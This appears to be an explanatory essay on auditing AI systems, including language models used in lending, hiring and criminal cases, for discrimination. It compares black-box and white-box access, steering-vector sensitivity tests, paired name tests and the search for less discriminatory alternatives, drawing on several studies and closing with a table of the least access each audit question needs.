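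The remaining three objections are about diagnosis. From outside, an auditor can't study a system's parts separately, can't get reliable explanations of its decisions and learns little about how to repair it. O'Neil replies that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong. She thinks someone else should fix it, because an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only fixable ones. That is a good argument for separating the two jobs, but a discrimination case may need a diagnosis well before any repairs. Workday, for instance, argues that the case against it lumps together three separate features, and outcomes alone can't show which feature scored a particular person.

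O'Neil's reply is weakest when an auditor wants assurance that no bias remains. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't prove that there are none. A large paired test can show that the average gap is close to zero for résumés and prompts like those tested, but it can't show that every possible applicant would get the same answer under another name.

Casper and colleagues suggest that internal evidence could help. An auditor can train a small program to read a trait, such as a user's politics, from the model's internal activity. If the program can't read the trait, the model is unlikely to be acting on it. The same check would be useful for race, but the program would be able to read race in many language models, since they can infer it from a résumé without a name. That wouldn't prove discrimination. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that a person's demographic identity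 can be readable inside a model and have little or no effect on its predictions.

### Black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its learned weights, and the trained model. An auditor can't determine how a system behaves from the data and the procedure alone, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system people face. Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access to it as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They compare this access to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor who has the weights can also inspect every part.

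How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. For New York City's Local Law 144, which concerns selection rates, Cen and Alur see no clear need for anything beyond black-box access and data on the people the tool assesses. An auditor needs more to answer questions about a developer's intentions or about how someone harmed by a decision can seek redress.

They also point out that a company has a reason to hand over data if the auditor presumes the company's system doesn't comply until the evidence shows otherwise, as in the rule proposed for Illinois car insurers.

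### Changing the attribute inside the model

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, compared the two levels of access on the same models. As a language model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept, and push the activations along it. They call this steering. An audit for gender bias in lending works like this:

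1. The auditor runs the model on sentences that range from stereotypically masculine to stereotypically feminine and calculates the direction in which the activations differ. Sentences that the model itself associates strongly with one sex count for more.
2. The auditor removes any statement of sex from the loan applications.
3. As the model processes each application, the auditor cancels any gender signal along that direction and adds a chosen amount, λ, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine).
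4. The auditor fits a straight line to the model's outputs at the different values of λ. The slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

The third step replaces the activations with:

New activations = activations − existing gender signal + λ × gender vector

If the predicted chance of bad credit is 45% at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 35% at 1, the slope is −5 percentage points.

Cyberey and colleagues tested small open models from 2024 on four invented tasks: judging defendants, rating 1,000 loan applicants, admitting students and answering medical exam questions. On admissions and medicine, both methods found little bias in most models, so steering doesn't always produce alarming results. The loan results differed more. In the table, a negative number means the model rated men as worse risks.

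| Model | Steering, two gender vectors | Stating the applicant's sex | Using strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1 and −4.8 | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.4 and −0.9 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.2 and −1.8 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B, trained for finance | −3.7 and −2.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

An auditor who only switched "male" to "female" would have found almost nothing in Llama 3.1 and a gap in the wrong direction in Fin-Llama3. But the last column also reports a black-box test, which the researchers added to check the steering results, using names that belong overwhelmingly to one sex. When they included less distinctive names, the gap for Llama 3.1 shrank to between 0.5 and 1.3 points. So the bias was detectable from outside, as O'Neil's battery of tests would require, and steering helped by showing that the first test had missed something. The effect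 sizes from steering and from the black-box tests are not strictly comparable, because the steering slope depends on how the researchers scaled the gender vector.

The methods' results differed more for defendants. The only evidence was a statement by the defendant, in either African American or mainstream white English. Saul, a model trained on legal texts, convicted 2.9 percentage points more often when the statement was in African American English, but 14.7 points less often when the prompt stated that the speaker was Black. Steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers gave a slope of +19.7 with one race vector and +4.6 with another. In the three general models, stating that the speaker was Black lowered convictions by 6 to 14 points, while steering raised them by about 2 to 7.

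Cyberey and colleagues consider steering more reliable because two vectors made from different texts usually gave similar results. But two vectors can agree and both be wrong, and the researchers did not check the results for defendants with a test like the one with names. It is also unclear which number matters to a defendant. A court's files might state a person's race or quote their words, but nobody would steer the model's activations.

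### Whether steering changes only the attribute

A push meant to change gender might also change how the model weighs an applicant's credit history. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the model's answers each input explained:

Sobol' index = variance of the average answer across values of one input ÷ total variance of the answers

For Llama 3.1, credit history had an index of 0.33 with no mention of gender and 0.34 with steering. For the five most important inputs in each model, steering never moved the index by more than 0.01. Stating the applicant's sex moved it by up to 0.02, and adding names moved it by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that steering left the model's use of the other inputs largely unchanged.

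The evidence that the vector represents only gender is weaker. The sentences used to build one of the gender vectors describe stereotypical traits, so the vector may partly measure how the model responds to, say, a caring personality. The researchers wanted to capture such associations, but a court might not accept that responding to them amounts to responding to sex. One of the race vectors has a similar problem because it came from dialect, which varies among Black Americans.

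Other research gives more reason for caution about steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied traits such as politeness and sentiment and found that quite different vectors can have nearly the same effect on a model's output. A vector that works therefore doesn't necessarily match the model's own representation of the trait. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering can work on average and still have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. In search software, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) found that the components carrying gender also helped to match search terms, so steering on gender could affect the matching too. Tests that vary names have a similar problem, because names signal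 class as well as race.

### Fair answers from a model that still represents race

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or white. They found no racial gap in its decisions. Inside the model, though, the difference between the two versions grew through most of the layers. Adding this difference back at a sensitive layer reversed nearly all the decisions the researchers were trying to change. The intervention changed many decisions in one racial direction but few in the other.

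The researchers added between 5 and 40 times the average difference that the names produced. At its normal strength, that difference changed nothing, so the result doesn't show that the model discriminates against mortgage applicants. The model passes this test by O'Neil's standard.

The study's results are more worrying for systems that change after an audit. The researchers made the model consistently biased by adding fewer than 6,000 trainable parameters to one layer, leaving its original 12 billion or so unchanged. They also used another language model to find prompts that introduced bias against applicants with Black names without openly asking for it. A lender that rewrites its prompt or retrains its model therefore can't rely on the old audit result.

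Inside access can also help developers repair a biased system. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried to remove racial bias from a small Gemma model that made admissions and hiring decisions. Its measured bias in hiring more than doubled when they told it not to discriminate, and some other instructions made it reject every applicant. They then found the part of the model's activations that encoded race and replaced each applicant's values there with the average across races, which reduced the bias by 37% to 57%. The repair could fail when they changed the format of the prompt, so a developer would have to test it again in the format its customers use.

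### What documents and data add

Much of what an auditor wants to know is outside a model's weights, for example in company records. Suppose an auditor queries a lender's model and finds that it refuses everyone from one postcode. The lender may have seen many defaults there, or may have copied an old rule that nobody checked. The refusals look the same in both cases, but the lender's records might show the reason, and whether anyone had warned that the rule would exclude mostly Black applicants.

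Documents also help auditors decide what to test. Casper and colleagues give the example of training data that came from an unrepresentative group of people, which suggests particular biases to look for. Pymetrics trained each model on a client's existing staff, so an auditor who knew this might start with the clients whose staff were least diverse. The developer's own test results would show which problems it already knew about.

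Companies worry that such access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at the company's offices under a duty of confidentiality.

US banking regulators already have something close to inside access, because they can send examiners to inspect a lender's compliance with anti-discrimination law without waiting for a complaint. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others about how lenders test their models. Many lenders check whether each input is a proxy for a protected attribute and whether it has a plausible connection to credit. Some sort the inputs into green, yellow and red lists, and ban the red ones. The interviewees said that regulators' examinations motivated this work more than the risk of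 private lawsuits did.

Inside access still has limits. One engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex because that seemed to satisfy regulators, although the law covers other attributes. Executives could also reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk. Since the interviews, the federal consumer finance regulator has removed disparate impact from its main rule on equal credit. Courts have consistently found that the underlying statute prohibits disparate impact, but examiners may now have less reason to ask about it.

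### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

Inside access also helps with the last step of a US disparate impact case, identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. In an afternoon, the lender can remove one input, years at the current address, and retrain the model. The new model still approves 60% of white applicants but now approves 53% of Black applicants, and it predicts repayment just as well. An outsider who can only send queries can't find this alternative by retraining the model.

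Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues asked about searched for a less discriminatory model by removing one input at a time. A few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the original. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative nearly always exists, because many different models can perform about equally well, and that companies should have a duty to look for one.

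A candidate model can also look fairer by luck. If a lender tries 1,000 models on the same 500 applicants, one may happen to have a small gap between groups for those people and a larger one for the next 500. Laufer and Raghavan (2024) therefore argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that comparing candidates requires data held back from the search. They add that no formula can fully define an acceptable alternative, so courts will also need a standard of what is reasonable.

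*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show that a fairer alternative exists without access to the company's model. The person suing needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. They train as few as seven small models, each with a different emphasis on equal selection rates, and plot each model's error against its gap in selection rates between groups. The best results form a curve, and a formula predicts where that curve would lie for models as large as the company's. If the company's model has a much wider gap than the predicted curve at the same error, a fairer model could have been just as accurate. Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on synthetic data, and they don't know whether a court would accept the result.

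### The least access for each question

The table assumes that the answers an auditor sees are the ones users get, and that the records are accurate.

| Question | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Do groups get different outcomes? | Records of real decisions, with each person's group |
| Does the system make more errors for one group? | The same records with the correct answers, or black-box access and a labelled test set |
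| Does changing a name or a stated sex change the answer? | Black-box access |
| Would a new system select groups at different rates? | Black-box access and data on realistic applicants |
| Which part of the system causes a gap? | Black-box access if the auditor can vary each part separately; otherwise code, records from each stage or white-box access |
| Why does a rule exist, and did the company know its effects? | Internal documents and test results |
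| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | Training data and held-back test data; perhaps only small samples and the model's size |
| Does the model represent race internally? | White-box access |
| Could a little retraining make a fair model biased? | Permission to retrain a copy |
| Is the system free of bias for every possible input? | No level of access can currently show this for a large language model |
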